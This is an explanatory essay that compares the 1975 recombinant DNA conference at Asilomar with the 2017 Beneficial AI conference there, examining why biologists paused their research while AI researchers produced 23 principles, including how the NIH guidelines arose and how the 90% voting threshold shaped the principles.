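# Why the 2017 Asilomar AI conference produced principles rather than a research pause

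## The two Asilomar meetings and the question they raise

Asilomar is a conference centre in Pacific Grove, California. Scientists have twice gone there to discuss whether their own work might do great harm. In February 1975 about 150 molecular biologists met for the International Conference on Recombinant DNA Molecules, and the US government issued laboratory rules for their field the following year. In January 2017 a group of about the same size met for Beneficial AI 2017, a conference on the future of AI. They produced 23 principles, one of which is that AI should benefit as many people as possible. The principles do not include a request to stop any particular kind of research.

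A research pause, or moratorium, is an agreement to stop a defined kind of research for a set time or until some condition is met. Biologists paused some of their research from July 1974, but AI had no such pause in 2017. The news site Quartz later drew the same contrast, writing that the AI conference "as yet, only has principles."

### What the biologists did

Recombinant DNA is DNA that a researcher makes by joining pieces from different organisms. A living cell can copy it along with the cell's own DNA. The technique depends on restriction enzymes, proteins that cut DNA at particular points. Baltimore (2017), one of the organisers of the 1975 meeting, explains in *Asilomar* that some of these enzymes leave "sticky ends" that will join up again. By 1974 researchers had used such enzymes to put toad DNA into *Escherichia coli*, a bacterium that lives in the human gut.

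In 1971 the Stanford biochemist Paul Berg planned to join bacterial genes to the DNA of SV40, a monkey virus that causes tumours in hamsters, and then put the hybrid into *E. coli*. Robert Pollack, a microbiologist at Cold Spring Harbor Laboratory, telephoned him to object, and Berg postponed the second step. Biologists were worried in large part because *E. coli* lives in the human gut. They feared that a bacterium with a cancer gene, a toxin or a new resistance to antibiotics might escape the laboratory, settle in people and spread. Nobody knew how likely this was, and it was hard to see how to find out without doing some of the experiments.

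The main dates are listed below. Most of the detail comes from *Asilomar and Recombinant DNA* (Fredrickson, 1991), a history by the man who became director of the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) in 1975.

- June 1973: at a summer conference in New Hampshire, the biochemist Herbert Boyer described an enzyme that could splice DNA of different origins. Participants voted to ask the National Academy of Sciences to look into the hazards.
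- July 1974: a small committee under Berg published a letter asking scientists throughout the world to join its members in "voluntarily deferring" two types of experiment. It also asked the NIH to draw up guidelines and called for an international meeting.
- 24–27 February 1975: the international meeting took place at Asilomar, and the participants agreed on terms for going back to work.
- July 1976: the NIH issued guidelines for the recombinant DNA research that it funded.

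The 1974 letter asked for a deferral, which is narrower than a general halt because it postpones a named class of experiments while other work continues. The 1975 terms relied mainly on containment, meaning physical or biological barriers that keep an experiment's product from escaping the laboratory or surviving outside it.

The biologists' pause began with the 1974 letter, before the 1975 Asilomar meeting. They went to Asilomar to work out how to start again, and the meeting replaced the pause with conditions for resuming, although a few kinds of experiment stayed off limits. Fredrickson describes the closing scene as an agreement on "the resumption of genetic experimentation."

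The biologists' pause began with the letter from Berg's committee in 1974, before the 1975 meeting. The committee asked for the deferral to last until scientists understood the hazards better or could stop the new molecules from spreading, so its request would still have stood if the 1975 meeting had ended without an agreement. If the 2017 meeting had ended without one, AI researchers would have carried on as before. The 1974 letter is therefore the closer comparison for a missing AI pause, and the question is why nobody in AI wrote a similar letter, either before the 2017 meeting or at it.

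### What happened in January 2017

The Future of Life Institute (FLI) organised the 2017 Asilomar conference. The physicist Max Tegmark and four others had founded the nonprofit in 2014 to keep powerful technologies from doing large-scale damage. FLI held its first AI conference in Puerto Rico in January 2015, where Elon Musk announced a $10 million donation for AI safety research. The programme this started later gave grants to 37 research teams. The 2017 event began with a workshop for those grant holders on 3–5 January, and the main conference followed on 5–8 January.

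*Beneficial AI 2017*, FLI's page for the event (Conn, 2017), lists five sponsors: Musk; Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype and FLI; the investor Alexander Tamas; the Open Philanthropy Project, a grant-making charity; and the Center for Brains, Minds, and Machines. The scientific committee included well-known AI professors such as Stuart Russell of Berkeley and Bart Selman of Cornell, along with Peter Norvig of Google and Eric Horvitz of Microsoft.

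After a reception on Thursday evening, the programme ran from Friday morning to Sunday lunch, with breakout groups in the early afternoons. Friday was mostly about economics, especially how automation would affect jobs and incomes. On Saturday morning, speakers discussed whether and how anyone would build human-level AI. The afternoon covered superintelligence, meaning an AI system far more capable than any human at nearly all intellectual tasks. Sunday morning covered law, policy and ethics. No session had stopping or slowing research as its stated subject. The closest was a question set for the superintelligence afternoon: "What can we do now to maximize the probability of a positive outcome?"

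The Future of Life Institute's *2017 Annual Report* (2018) puts the attendance at 146. Attendees included many of the people who ran the leading AI laboratories: Demis Hassabis of DeepMind, Yann LeCun of Facebook, Andrew Ng of Baidu, and Sam Altman, Ilya Sutskever and Dario Amodei of OpenAI. Larry Page and Eric Schmidt, from Google's top leadership, also attended. If a few dozen people could have agreed to pause AI research in early 2017, many of them were at the conference.

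The blogger Scott Alexander, who attended, wrote in *Notes From The Asilomar Conference On Beneficial AI* (Slate Star Codex, 2017) that most participants were American or European. They realised during the meeting that they lacked comparable contacts among AI researchers in China and Russia.

*Getting democracy wrong* (Blue and Hogan, 2024), an academic critique of the principles, mistakenly puts attendance at the 2017 conference at "over 1000 participants." FLI's published list, which includes the organisers, has a little over 150 names. Blue and Hogan may have confused attendance with signatures, because FLI invited other people to sign the principles online and counted 1,273 AI researchers among the signatories for 2017. Their chronology of the 1970s is sound.

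The guest list was also much more mixed than in 1975. Baltimore told the biologists at their opening session that the organisers had chosen them for their expertise or involvement in the science. FLI invited AI researchers but also economists, philosophers, lawyers, the psychologist Daniel Kahneman and the head of the American Civil Liberties Union. Alexander shared a car from the airport with two computer science professors, the inventor of the cryptocurrency Ethereum and a UN chemical weapons inspector. A group like that is well suited to a broad conversation, but less obviously suited to drawing up laboratory rules, which took the biologists days of technical talk among specialists.

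Press access also differed. In 1975 the organisers invited sixteen journalists, on condition that they file no stories until the meeting ended, and kept audio recordings as an archive. The 2017 meeting was private. FLI posted talks and panels only where the speaker approved, and conference policy discouraged attendees from reporting who had said what. Most of the evidence about 2017 therefore consists of polished talks, FLI's accounts and a handful of recollections. If someone proposed a pause in conversation and others talked them out of it, there may be no record.

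The meeting produced a list of 23 principles, which FLI published later that month. FLI included only principles that at least 90% of the attendees supported. By 31 January more than 1,500 people had signed the list, according to the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk at Cambridge (CSER, 2017), whose three co-founders all spoke at the conference.

### Was the choice of Asilomar deliberate?

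The parallel between the two meetings is so close that writers tend to assume somebody planned it. Harvard International Review's *The Asilomar Conference and Contemporary AI Controversies* calls the choice of site "no coincidence," but cites no organiser. The journalist Cade Metz opened his February 2017 *WIRED* article on the AI conference with the geneticists of 1975. He drew the comparison again in a 2018 *New York Times* article, *Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk and the Feud Over Killer Robots*. Both times he made the comparison himself rather than attributing it to FLI.

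FLI's people saw the 2017 conference as a sequel to the Puerto Rico meeting. Tegmark (2017), who began the epilogue of *Life 3.0* on the flight home, calls it "this Puerto Rico sequel" in that book. The conference page and the annual report describe it in the same way, and the year 1975 does not appear in any of the three. Asilomar is also a pleasant place to hold a conference within reach of San Francisco, which could explain the choice of venue. Stanford scientists had liked it for years before Berg first took biologists there in 1973.

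Still, the organisers were probably aware of the parallel with 1975 and perhaps enjoyed it. People in their circle knew about the earlier conference. Katja Grace, who spoke at the grant holders' workshop, had already written a long study of it as a case of scientists dealing with a risk. But there is no statement from the organisers that they chose the site because of the parallel, and no sign that they meant to repeat what the biologists had done.

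The organisers' stated aims were different. The Future of Life Institute's *A Principled AI Discussion in Asilomar* (2017) gives the purpose as "to discern the AI community's shared vision for AI, should it exist." Tegmark writes that the team wanted to learn what, "if anything," such a diverse community agreed on. The organisers said they hoped the principles would supply "aspirational goals," and the Future of Life Institute's *FLI January, 2017 Newsletter* (2017) repeated this hope to subscribers.

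The organisers also wanted to make the subject respectable. In the annual report Tegmark called the conference a milestone in "mainstreaming" the safety of human-level and more capable AI. Alexander, who was in the audience, called it in part "a coming-out party for AI safety research." He retold a story from one of the talks about a postdoctoral researcher who hid his study of AI safety from his professor, who was also studying it in secret. Organisers who want such people to work openly have a strong reason to look for statements that nearly everyone can sign, and a call to stop work is unlikely to be one.

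As far as the record shows, nobody running the 2017 meeting attempted a pause, so the meeting was not a failed attempt at one. That leaves the question of why the organisers kept a pause off the agenda. There may have been nothing sensible to pause, or they may have known that the field would never go along with it.

### Two explanations, and four things a pause needs

The first explanation is that AI offered little to pause. Berg's committee could describe the experiments it feared, and a biologist reading its letter could tell whether the next week's work was on the list. In 2017, FLI was most concerned about superintelligence, which nobody knew how to build. On this view, the conference would have produced principles rather than a pause however well organised AI researchers were.

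The second explanation is that the AI field was poorly suited to self-governance, in which researchers set and keep limits on their own work without the state ordering them to. *Harvard International Review* points out that many of the recombinant DNA researchers worked together across universities, whereas most AI developers work for competing private companies. Patrick Lin, a philosopher who attended in 2017, told *Gizmodo* that drafting the principles was standard-setting "in a field that has no cohesive identity" (quoted in Stanford CIS's *These 23 Principles Could Help Us Avoid an AI Apocalypse*). If this explanation is right, AI researchers would have failed to maintain a pause even if they had faced a clearly dangerous experiment.

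Both explanations could be partly true, and they are hard to separate using 2017 alone, because the technology was vague and the field was loosely organised at the same time. A pause needs four things, and biology in 1974 had some version of each.

For a research pause to happen, someone has to put forward a proposal that can pass. Berg's came out of a one-day meeting of seven scientists at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, so only a few people had to agree to it before it went out under the Academy's name. The proposal also has to identify experiments that can be clearly defined, as Berg's did with the two types that were deferred. Finally, enough researchers have to want to stop. Berg remembered Norton Zinder, one of the seven, saying that if they had "any guts at all" they would tell people not to do these experiments.

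Last, a pause needs a compliance mechanism, which is anything that detects or penalises a breach, such as a funding condition, an inspection or a law. The 1974 deferral was formally voluntary, but the NIH was a major funder of molecular biology and could attach conditions to its grants, as it did two years later.

The first explanation is better if AI in 2017 lacked only a definable experiment to pause, and the second is better if it lacked only someone to enforce a pause. Reluctance to stop is harder to interpret, because a researcher may see nothing worth stopping, or may see a reason to stop but worry that a rival laboratory will continue.

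## How biologists' restraint worked from 1974 to 1976

The biologists set out their restraint in three documents: the letter of July 1974, a statement after the 1975 meeting, and the NIH guidelines of 1976. Compliance with the letter was voluntary, but by 1976 anyone who wanted NIH money for this research had to follow detailed rules about which bacteria to use and what kind of room to work in.

### What the 1974 letter asked for

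Berg's committee made four requests in a letter, which Baltimore, who signed it, reproduces. The first, and the only one to stop any work, was to defer two types of experiment. Type 1 involved plasmids, small loops of DNA that a bacterium copies separately from its main chromosome. The committee asked biologists not to build plasmids that might give bacteria a new resistance to antibiotics or a new ability to make toxins. It also asked them not to combine resistances to several useful antibiotics in one plasmid unless that combination already existed in nature. Type 2 was joining DNA from animal viruses, including those that cause tumours, to plasmids or to other viral DNA that copies itself.

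These descriptions are mostly about the materials used, so a biologist could tell that a plasmid contained DNA from a monkey virus without working out how dangerous the plasmid would be.

The committee's second request was only for caution in joining animal DNA to plasmids or to the DNA of phages, which are viruses that infect bacteria. It wrote that such experiments "should not be undertaken lightly" because many animal cells contain stretches of DNA that also occur in tumour viruses. It did not ask anyone to postpone them, so work like the toad DNA experiment could continue.

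The other two requests were to set up the NIH advisory committee and to hold the international meeting. The committee that made the requests meant the deferral to apply to all scientists, whoever paid for their work. Its members admitted that they were judging "potential rather than demonstrated risk" and that some worthwhile experiments might never happen as a result.

Seven people attended the one-day meeting, but eleven signed the letter. According to an account Fredrickson relays, Stanley Cohen, a plasmid specialist at Stanford, learned that nobody from his field had attended. He feared that the committee would restrict his research in particular, and threatened to write his own letter. Berg asked him to sign the committee's letter instead, and later invited three more people to sign, including Boyer. Cohen and Boyer had developed the new plasmid technique together, so the final letter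 had the support of the two people who perhaps had the most to lose from it.

Grace (2015) reports in *The Asilomar Conference* that the committee kept its list of deferred experiments short partly to make other scientists more likely to accept it.

Reactions to the letter varied. Roy Curtiss, a microbiologist at the University of Alabama, sent hundreds of colleagues a 16-page memorandum in which he promised to stop Type 1 experiments he was already doing. He also argued for tighter restrictions. Ephraim Anderson, who ran a public health laboratory in London, complained that the letter was pompous. *Nature* had dropped a word when printing the letter, which made it look as if the committee had banned his long-running research.

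Baltimore writes that no violation came to light except in the Soviet Union, while Grace says that compliance was universal. Nobody enforced the deferral in the United States, so both are reporting only that they know of no American breach. In France, a government research agency enforced a similar moratorium that summer through its grant reviews. The pause lasted only about seven months, which must have made it easier to bear.

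The biologists' restraint did not put commercial plans on hold. In November 1974 Stanford University applied for a patent on the basic technique (Yi, 2025, *Asilomar, Gene Cloning's Origins, and Its Commercial Fate*). Berg knew about the patent effort while helping to organise the Asilomar meeting.

### Four days at Asilomar

Berg, Baltimore, Sydney Brenner, Richard Roblin and Maxine Singer ran the 1975 meeting. Their *Report of the Organizing Committee of the Asilomar Conference* explains that they asked groups of specialists to write proposals in advance so that the participants would have something definite to argue over.

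In Fredrickson's account, the plasmid and phage group, under Richard Novick, brought a long and very cautious report that classified many kinds of experiment. Anderson asked which of the group's members had experience with organisms that cause epidemics, and they sheepishly admitted they had too little. When James Watson, who had signed the 1974 letter, called for ending the moratorium without the kind of restrictions Novick's group wanted, Singer asked him what had changed in six months.

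The animal virus group arrived without a draft and wrote a short one there. Most of its members thought work could resume under existing National Cancer Institute rules for tumour viruses, with some exceptions. Andrew Lewis, a virologist at the NIH, wrote a minority report on his own, arguing that biologists should wait until they had developed safer carriers for the DNA. A day later the group changed its position and agreed to require biological as well as physical barriers for experiments that put viral DNA into bacteria.

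Brenner had helped popularize that idea. He led a session on biological containment, which means using bacteria and plasmids too weak to survive outside the laboratory. Some of the phage specialists then worked late into the night and had a design for a safer phage by morning. Biological containment gave the meeting a way to let research go ahead without depending entirely on scarce high-security laboratories.

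On Wednesday evening a panel of lawyers spoke. Alexander Capron of the University of Pennsylvania told the scientists that some regulation was necessary and that public bodies would insist on having a say. Roger Dworkin of Indiana University, who had written to Berg asking to speak, explained what might happen in court if an experiment hurt someone. He discussed negligence and strict liability, under which a laboratory could have to pay even if it had been careful. He also suggested that the US secretary of labor might have final authority over recombinant DNA rules under workplace safety laws.

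The talk alarmed the audience. Fredrickson thinks it made the scientists more determined to finish the job themselves, and Grace found that participants and observers widely agreed. Fear of outside control was therefore one reason for their restraint, alongside fear of a dangerous microbe.

The organisers stayed up that night to write a provisional statement, and each participant had a copy on Thursday morning. Berg hoped to reach agreement without a series of ballots, but Brenner proposed testing the participants' reaction to one sentence: "Work should proceed, but with appropriate safeguards; the pause is over." Nearly everyone voted in favour. The participants then argued about details until lunch, taking several more polls. One man shouted that the organisers had "prostituted" his working group's statement.

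At noon Berg called for a show of hands on the whole text. If the participants rejected it, the 1974 deferral would stay in force. One participant counted about four votes against. Fredrickson names five: Watson, Cohen, the geneticist Joshua Lederberg, Waclaw Szybalski of Wisconsin and Philippe Kourilsky of the Pasteur Institute in Paris. Cohen protested that he could not support a text without seeing its wording.

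The vote probably makes the meeting look more united than it was. Anderson remained a severe critic of the conference but voted yes because he had not had time to consider all the issues and so could not reject the text outright. Grace also reports Cohen and Boyer's claim that the atmosphere was so unpleasant that people were afraid to vote as they really thought. Both men disliked the process, but by most accounts the meeting was heated.

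The participants also did not vote on the final wording. They agreed that the organisers would redraft the statement afterwards, taking account of the ballots and written comments. Berg and colleagues then left out the fifth section of the provisional text, partly because the participants had not discussed it and partly because it applied mainly to American institutions. Instead, they sent the Academy a separate outline of possible ways to monitor compliance. The published statement therefore set out what scientists should do but included no compliance mechanism.

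### Matching the laboratory to the risk

*Summary Statement of the Asilomar Conference on Recombinant DNA Molecules* (Berg, Baltimore and colleagues, 1975), which the organisers published in June 1975, started from two principles: a scientist should plan containment as an essential part of the experiment, and its strength should match the estimated risk as closely as possible. It set out four levels of containment. In the table, a vector is the plasmid or virus that carries the foreign DNA, and a host is the cell that receives it.

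| Level | Kind of experiment | Laboratory | Hosts and vectors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minimal | Scientists can assess the hazard accurately and expect very little | Lab coats, no food or smoking, prompt disinfection | No special requirement |
| Low | The organism is new, but the evidence suggests it will not be much more harmful | No pipetting by mouth, staff-only access, safety cabinets for work that creates a fine spray | Existing vectors, until safer ones become available |
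| Moderate | The result could well cause disease or ecological damage | Gloves, filters on vacuum lines, air pressure below that outside | Only those that multiply poorly outside the laboratory |
| High | The harm could be severe | Air locks, showers on leaving, treatment of air and waste | Rigorously tested types that grow only in the laboratory |

The two kinds of barrier backed each other up. Weakened bacteria reduced the risk from a careless technician, and a sealed room was a safeguard in case the bacteria turned out to be tougher than expected. Berg and colleagues expected the biological barriers to provide more of the protection, and thought weakened strains could make experiments safer "by many orders of magnitude."

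Some experiments stayed off limits. The organisers asked scientists not to clone DNA from highly dangerous disease organisms or DNA containing toxin genes. They also ruled out growing more than 10 litres of any culture whose recombinant DNA could make a harmful product.

This list differed from the one in the 1974 letter. Experiments with toxin genes stayed on it, but most work with animal virus DNA, which had been Type 2, could now go ahead at the moderate level with weakened hosts and vectors. Scientists could make a known human pathogen resistant to more antibiotics in a moderate- or high-risk laboratory, depending on how dangerous the organism was.

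The organisers called all these ratings provisional. They acknowledged that nobody knew much about how laboratory bacteria survived in the outside world, or whether foreign DNA would help or hinder their survival. They recommended regular meetings to revise the scheme and left enforcement to national bodies. Until those bodies acted, they asked individual scientists to use the statement as a guide.

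### One experiment, from risk estimate to laboratory

Suppose a biologist wanted to find and study one monkey gene by cutting up all of a monkey's DNA, joining the pieces to plasmids and growing them in *E. coli*. Biologists called this a shotgun experiment because the researcher does not know in advance what is on each piece.

In July 1974 this was an experiment to weigh carefully. Berg's committee had not asked anyone to defer it.

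At Asilomar, the working group on DNA from animals and plants put all shotgun experiments in its highest hazard class, but the organisers settled on the moderate level for an experiment with monkey DNA. They reasoned that the DNA of warm-blooded animals was more likely than that of other animals or plants to contain hidden viruses that could make people ill, and they were most concerned about primates. The biologist would need a moderate-risk laboratory and a host and vector that grew poorly outside it. Suitable weakened strains were still in development in early 1975, so even a biologist with the right laboratory could not start work yet. The biologist also had to keep the resulting bacteria under these conditions until the monkey DNA in them had been fully characterised.

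The NIH made the requirements stricter in 1976. It rated laboratories from P1 to P4 (the most secure) and *E. coli* systems from EK1 to EK3. EK1 was the standard laboratory strain with ordinary vectors. For EK2, researchers had to show in laboratory tests that genes on the vector would almost never survive in natural conditions. For EK3, they also had to confirm this in animals, including humans or other primates.

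The monkey experiment now required either P3 with EK3 or P4 with EK2. Singer (1977) points out in *A Summary of the National Institutes of Health (USA) Guidelines* that nobody had yet submitted an EK3 system for approval, so the biologist would have to find one of the few P4 laboratories.

There were several ways to reduce the requirement:

- If the DNA came from uncontaminated embryonic tissue, which was less likely to contain viruses, P3 with EK2 was enough.
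- If the biologist first purified the wanted piece to 99% and showed that it had no harmful genes, the requirement dropped by one step, for example from P4 to P3.
- Once the biologist had fully characterised the cloned DNA and had good evidence that it was harmless, work could continue at P2 with EK1.

The scheme gave researchers a reason to find out more about the hazard, because knowing more let them work in a less restrictive laboratory. It also made "the pause is over" a little misleading, since the rules for this experiment after the pause were much tighter than the advice during it.

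### How advice became a condition of funding

The NIH's new advisory committee met the day after the conference and adopted the provisional statement as interim rules for federally supported laboratories, without waiting for the final text.

Writing permanent rules took another sixteen months. According to NIH's *Recombinant DNA Research Guidelines* (1976), a subcommittee produced a first draft, and the full committee approved a version in July 1975. Many scientists wrote to criticise it, most because they thought it too lax. A second subcommittee revised it, and in December the full committee compared three versions line by line and voted on each item. Fredrickson then held a public meeting in February 1976, with advisers on law, ethics, consumer affairs and the environment.

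The committee wrote that the hazards could be "guessed at, speculated about, or voted upon," but that most of the data needed to settle the matter did not exist. It still wrote rules that a laboratory could follow, because it only had to agree on which experiments needed which precautions.

Fredrickson released the guidelines on 23 June 1976, and they appeared in the *Federal Register*, the US government's official journal, on 7 July. NIH (1976) announced that they applied from the day of release to its own laboratories, grantees and contractors. NIH's *Guidelines. Recombinant DNA research* confirms that they were stricter than what the biologists had agreed at Asilomar. They also forbade more experiments, adding any deliberate release of an organism containing recombinant DNA and the transfer of drug resistance to microbes not known to acquire it naturally if this could compromise a useful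 treatment.

Compliance worked through the ordinary grant system. Singer sets out the steps:

1. The lead scientist estimated the hazard and stated in the grant application which containment the project would use.
2. The application had to certify that suitable facilities, procedures and training were in place. The scientist's institution had to set up a biohazard committee, which could inspect the facilities.
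3. The NIH panel that judged the application's scientific merit also reviewed the risk estimate.
4. If the panel and the scientist could not agree, the matter went to the NIH's advisory committee or its new recombinant DNA office.
5. After work began, the scientist had to report accidents and any serious illness among the staff.

FLI had no comparable hold over AI research in 2017.

The guidelines were never law. The original version bound only research with NIH support (Congressional Research Service, 1982). Other federal agencies later agreed to require the scientists they funded to follow it, including the National Science Foundation and the Department of Defense by January 1977. Agencies could enforce the rules on anyone they funded, but companies that paid for their own research were free to ignore them.

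Grace found that companies followed the rules anyway, and more rigorously than most universities did. She puts this down to social pressure, strong incentives and larger safety budgets. Yi sees little evidence that the rules controlled the technology effectively, and points out that researchers at the University of California, San Francisco, broke them in the race to clone the insulin gene. His example doesn't contradict Grace's finding, because it comes from a university laboratory. But it does show that grant conditions could fail to restrain researchers when a commercial reward was close.

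### How much of the usual story is true

In her case study for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a Berkeley nonprofit that worked on the risks of advanced AI, Grace examined whether the 1975 Asilomar conference was a useful precedent for that work. She tested the usual story that scientists saw a danger in their own work, stopped, wrote sensible rules and kept everyone safe.

She accepts much of this account, including that eminent biologists raised the alarm about their own field, that other scientists observed the moratorium, and that laboratories widely followed the rules. She credits the pause mostly to informal pressure among scientists, because the moratorium held without enforcement.

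Grace concludes that the dangers were "close to non-existent," so the biologists' restraint probably did not prevent a disaster. Baltimore agrees that the guidelines were too strict in hindsight. The precautions may still have been reasonable, because even a small chance of a catastrophe can justify them. Fredrickson argues that people should judge the conference only by what its participants could have known in 1975. Grace found no agreement among scientists about whether the participants should have known better.

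She also concludes that the rules would have helped somewhat if the danger had been real, though the weakened *E. coli* turned out to be hardier than its designers believed. In one of her examples, a dangerous organism escapes about once a month, and better procedures halve the chance of an outbreak. Those procedures would halve the problem if the organism caused stomach aches, but would delay the disaster by only about a month if it could destroy civilisation.

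Grace is not sure the biologists would have shut down a large part of their field, even if it had looked riskier. Many wanted to get on with their experiments and keep regulators away. They also tended to see danger in other people's work but not in their own. Pollack, whose telephone call to Berg had started the discussion, said he would probably have explained away his worries if his own research had been at stake.

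Grace's most useful finding for a comparison with AI is that the biologists were dealing with experiments they could already do, and in some cases had planned. She looked for signs that they were preparing for dangers fifteen or more years away and found almost none. The 1975 Asilomar conference is therefore good evidence that scientists can pause work when the risk is immediate, but much weaker evidence about a risk like superintelligence, which most people in 2017 expected to be a long way off.

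### What the scheme left out

The organisers kept biological weapons and the genetic alteration of humans off the agenda. Even so, one working group warned of military uses in its report and recommended an international treaty to ban them.

Members of the public had no say in the decision either. On the third day of the 1975 conference, participants received an open letter from Science for the People, a group of politically active scientists. The letter's nine signatories, who included several molecular biologists, were not at the conference. They did not believe their profession was capable of "wisely regulating this development alone," and they wanted the moratorium to continue until arrangements were made for the public to take part. The conference never formally discussed the letter.

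Many scientists wanted open discussion but did not want to hand over control. *Asilomar Conference on Laboratory Precautions When Conducting Recombinant DNA Research* (Peterson, 2010) distinguishes radicals, who wanted the public to help decide which research should happen at all, from reformers, who thought scientists should take the lead because they understood the risks. The organisers' approach was close to the reformers'. The NIH heard some outside views at its public meeting, but its technical committee had only one non-scientist when it issued the guidelines. The city of Cambridge, Massachusetts, later imposed its own ban on the research and set up a review board made up mostly of non-scientists.

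The meeting's other large omission was business. The historian Sheldon Krimsky complained that the participants considered only the experiments they wanted to do and ignored commercial uses. Yi quotes a scientist who attended and later regretted that the meeting did "little or nothing" about the effects of big business on universities and society.

Berg and Baltimore have both defended the narrow agenda. They believe the meeting succeeded largely because it stuck to scientific questions. This is plausible, because specialists could at least argue about whether a bacterium would survive in the gut, but they had no special authority on whether anyone should alter human genes. Baltimore did not think the method would work for everything. In July 2017 he said that the current questions about embryos and gene editing were "religious, ethical and moral," and that the public needed to be more involved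 in answering them.

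## How the 23 principles were drafted and voted on

The Future of Life Institute (FLI) started from existing documents, whereas Berg and his fellow organisers of the 1975 meeting had asked specialists to write new proposals. FLI reviewed reports on the opportunities and threats of AI and compiled a long list of opinions on how to manage the technology. It then looked for overlaps, simplified the opinions where it could, and turned the list into a first set of principles.

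In *Patrick Lin Interview*, Conn (2017) asked the philosopher Patrick Lin why he had signed the finished list. Lin called it "something like a meta-analysis" of earlier proposals, meaning that FLI had pooled them as researchers pool the results of earlier studies. He mentioned lists from Stanford, the engineers' association IEEE and the White House.

Starting this way made a pause less likely. A team looking for overlap keeps ideas that several reports share and tends to drop those that appear in only one. Unless several reports had asked for a halt to some kind of AI research, an attendee would probably have had to propose one.

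Before the conference, FLI surveyed attendees for improvements and additional principles, and revised the list significantly in response. Any of them could have proposed a research pause in the survey without having to defend it in front of colleagues. FLI has not said whether anyone did.

### Two afternoons of breakout groups

At the conference, small groups discussed the revised list. Conn's programme lists two-hour breakout sessions after lunch on Friday and Saturday, but it doesn't show how much of that time went to the principles. The Future of Life Institute told its newsletter subscribers that the groups had discussed "what basic principles we could all agree on." A group with that task will tend to set aside a proposal that divides its members.

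The groups produced several new principles, improved existing ones, and in several cases wrote competing versions of the same principle. The Future of Life Institute then surveyed all the attendees about every version of every principle and kept those that at least 90% supported. The institute says all of this happened at Asilomar. The last breakout session ended at three on Saturday afternoon and people left after lunch on Sunday, so the organisers had less than a day to sort out the groups' suggestions and collect everyone's answers.

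Scott Alexander wrote on Slate Star Codex about a lunch session at which people were supposed to discuss the principles, perhaps reword them, and decide which ones they supported. He thought most of the principles were "generic platitudes." Watching brilliant people debate them reminded him of a sensory deprivation tank, where people start to hallucinate because they have so little to sense.

The discussions varied a lot between tables. A Harvard philosophy professor moderated Alexander's table, explained the moral reasoning behind each suggestion and led the group to an answer that seemed obvious in hindsight. Alexander's friends at other tables told him some people rolled their eyes at the whole project while others became very emotional about it. His girlfriend said other tables "did everything short of come to blows."

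Gizmodo Australia also reported that the discussions were often contentious, though neither it nor Alexander explains what the arguments were about. It seems odd that people would argue fiercely over platitudes. They may have been arguing over stronger versions that were later dropped, or over what a vague sentence would commit them to.

The organisers were content with loose wording. Discussing the principle that AI research should aim at "beneficial intelligence," Anthony Aguirre, a physicist and one of the organisers, told Gizmodo, "We hope people will interpret it in many ways." In 2017, FLI's website called the list "by no means comprehensive" and "certainly open to differing interpretations," as Grebey reports in *Stephen Hawking and Elon Musk Endorse 23 Principles for A.I*. FLI might therefore have ended up with loose wording under any voting rule.

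### What FLI published

The Future of Life Institute appears never to have published a draft of the principles, a vote count or any rejected principles. Its account of the process describes the steps but gives no numbers apart from the 23 principles and the 90% threshold. Its *Discussion About the Asilomar AI Principles*, an index of posts and interviews, lists no such documents either.

The 1975 text is easier to trace because Berg and colleagues attached the working groups' papers, the provisional statement and the revised statement to their report. A reader can see what changed between the last morning of the meeting and the final version.

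For 2017, we can only work backwards from the finished text, and Principle 19, Capability Caution, is a good candidate for this. The Future of Life Institute's *Asilomar AI Principles* (2017) opens this principle with "There being no consensus" and then advises against assuming too confidently that AI's abilities will stop at any particular level. The opening acknowledges a disagreement, and people on both sides could accept the advice.

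Two researchers who attended and signed the list read this principle differently. Roman Yampolskiy of the University of Louisville told the Future of Life Institute (FLI) that people should assume AI will become as capable as it can, and prepare for that. Dan Weld of the University of Washington agreed with the wording because he opposed any unjustified assumptions. But he said the principle bothered him because it seemed to imply that superhuman AI was an immediate danger, and he was much more worried about job losses and terrorists. Without the earlier versions, nobody can tell whether "there being no consensus" was in FLI's first draft or was added at Asilomar to win over people like Weld.

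The same problem affects anything missing from the list. Bill Hibbard, a researcher who writes about AI safety, had been invited to FLI's 2015 conference but not to this one. In *The Asilomar AI Principles Should Include Transparency About the Purpose and Means* (2017), he refused to sign because the list did not require developers to tell the public what advanced AI systems are for and how they work. He thought that he or two of his co-authors could have argued for this requirement if FLI had invited them. There is no evidence that anyone put such a principle to a vote.

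The absence of a pause from the 23 principles doesn't show that participants rejected one, because the final list would exclude a clause that nobody proposed as well as one that won 89% of the vote.

### What a 90% threshold does

Under a 90% threshold, slightly more than a tenth of the voters can block a principle that everyone else wants. In a hypothetical vote of 120 people, a principle would need 108 votes to pass, so 13 refusals would block it.

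Suppose two versions of a safety principle were on the ballot. The strong version, a specific instruction to laboratories, has 80% support, and the mild version, a statement of hope, has 95%.

| Hypothetical text | For | Against | Support | Simple majority | 90% rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong version | 96 | 24 | 80% | Passes | Fails |
| Mild version | 114 | 6 | 95% | Passes | Passes |
| Any text with 13 refusals | 107 | 13 | 89.2% | Passes | Fails |

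The mild version goes on the list even if all 96 supporters of the strong version preferred the strong one. Someone who reads only the list might think the participants wanted no more than the mild version, when four out of five were willing to go further.

If the 120 voters were ranked by how strict a text each would accept, starting with the most reluctant, a simple majority could pass a text only as strict as the 60th voter would accept. Under the 90% rule, the limit would be what the 13th voter would accept. The higher threshold therefore lets a voter near the most reluctant end of the group, rather than one near the middle, determine how strict the text can be.

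This assumes that people reject a text only because it is too demanding, but some may reject it because it is too weak, as Hibbard did with the whole list. If enough people felt that way, a mild version could fail too. Still, people can probably tolerate a weak statement more easily than a demand they disagree with. Lin had doubts about the wording of several principles, including what "beneficial" meant and who would decide, but he signed because they seemed to be heading in the right direction and others could clarify them later.

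The threshold also applied to each principle separately, so 90% of participants did not necessarily agree with the whole list. If each principle had exactly 90% support and people's opinions on different principles were independent, only about 9% of participants (0.9^23) would support all 23. The real share was surely much higher, because some principles must have had more than 90% support and the same people probably objected to several of them. But FLI's figure is compatible with most participants disliking at least one principle. Alexander made a related point about AI safety research in general, which was that people left the conference believing that everyone there thought it worthwhile, whether or not everyone did.

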